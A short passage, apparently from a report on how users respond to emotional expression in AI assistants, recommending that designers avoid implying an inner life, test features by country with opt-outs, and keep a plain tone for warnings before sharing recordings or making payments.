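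These findings suggest that designers should spend more effort on the qualities users mention unprompted, such as following the conversation and replying at a natural speed, than on making AI seem to have an inner life. "I can see why that's frustrating, and here is how to cancel" keeps most of the warmth of "I'm so upset for you" without claiming a feeling. Companies also have reason to test these features in each country and let people turn them off, since the same features may please Brazilian users and annoy Japanese ones.

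A voice assistant that jokes with its owner all day could still use the same flat warning every time it asks to share a recording or make a payment. The change of tone might be slightly unpleasant, but it would remind the owner that they are dealing with a company.
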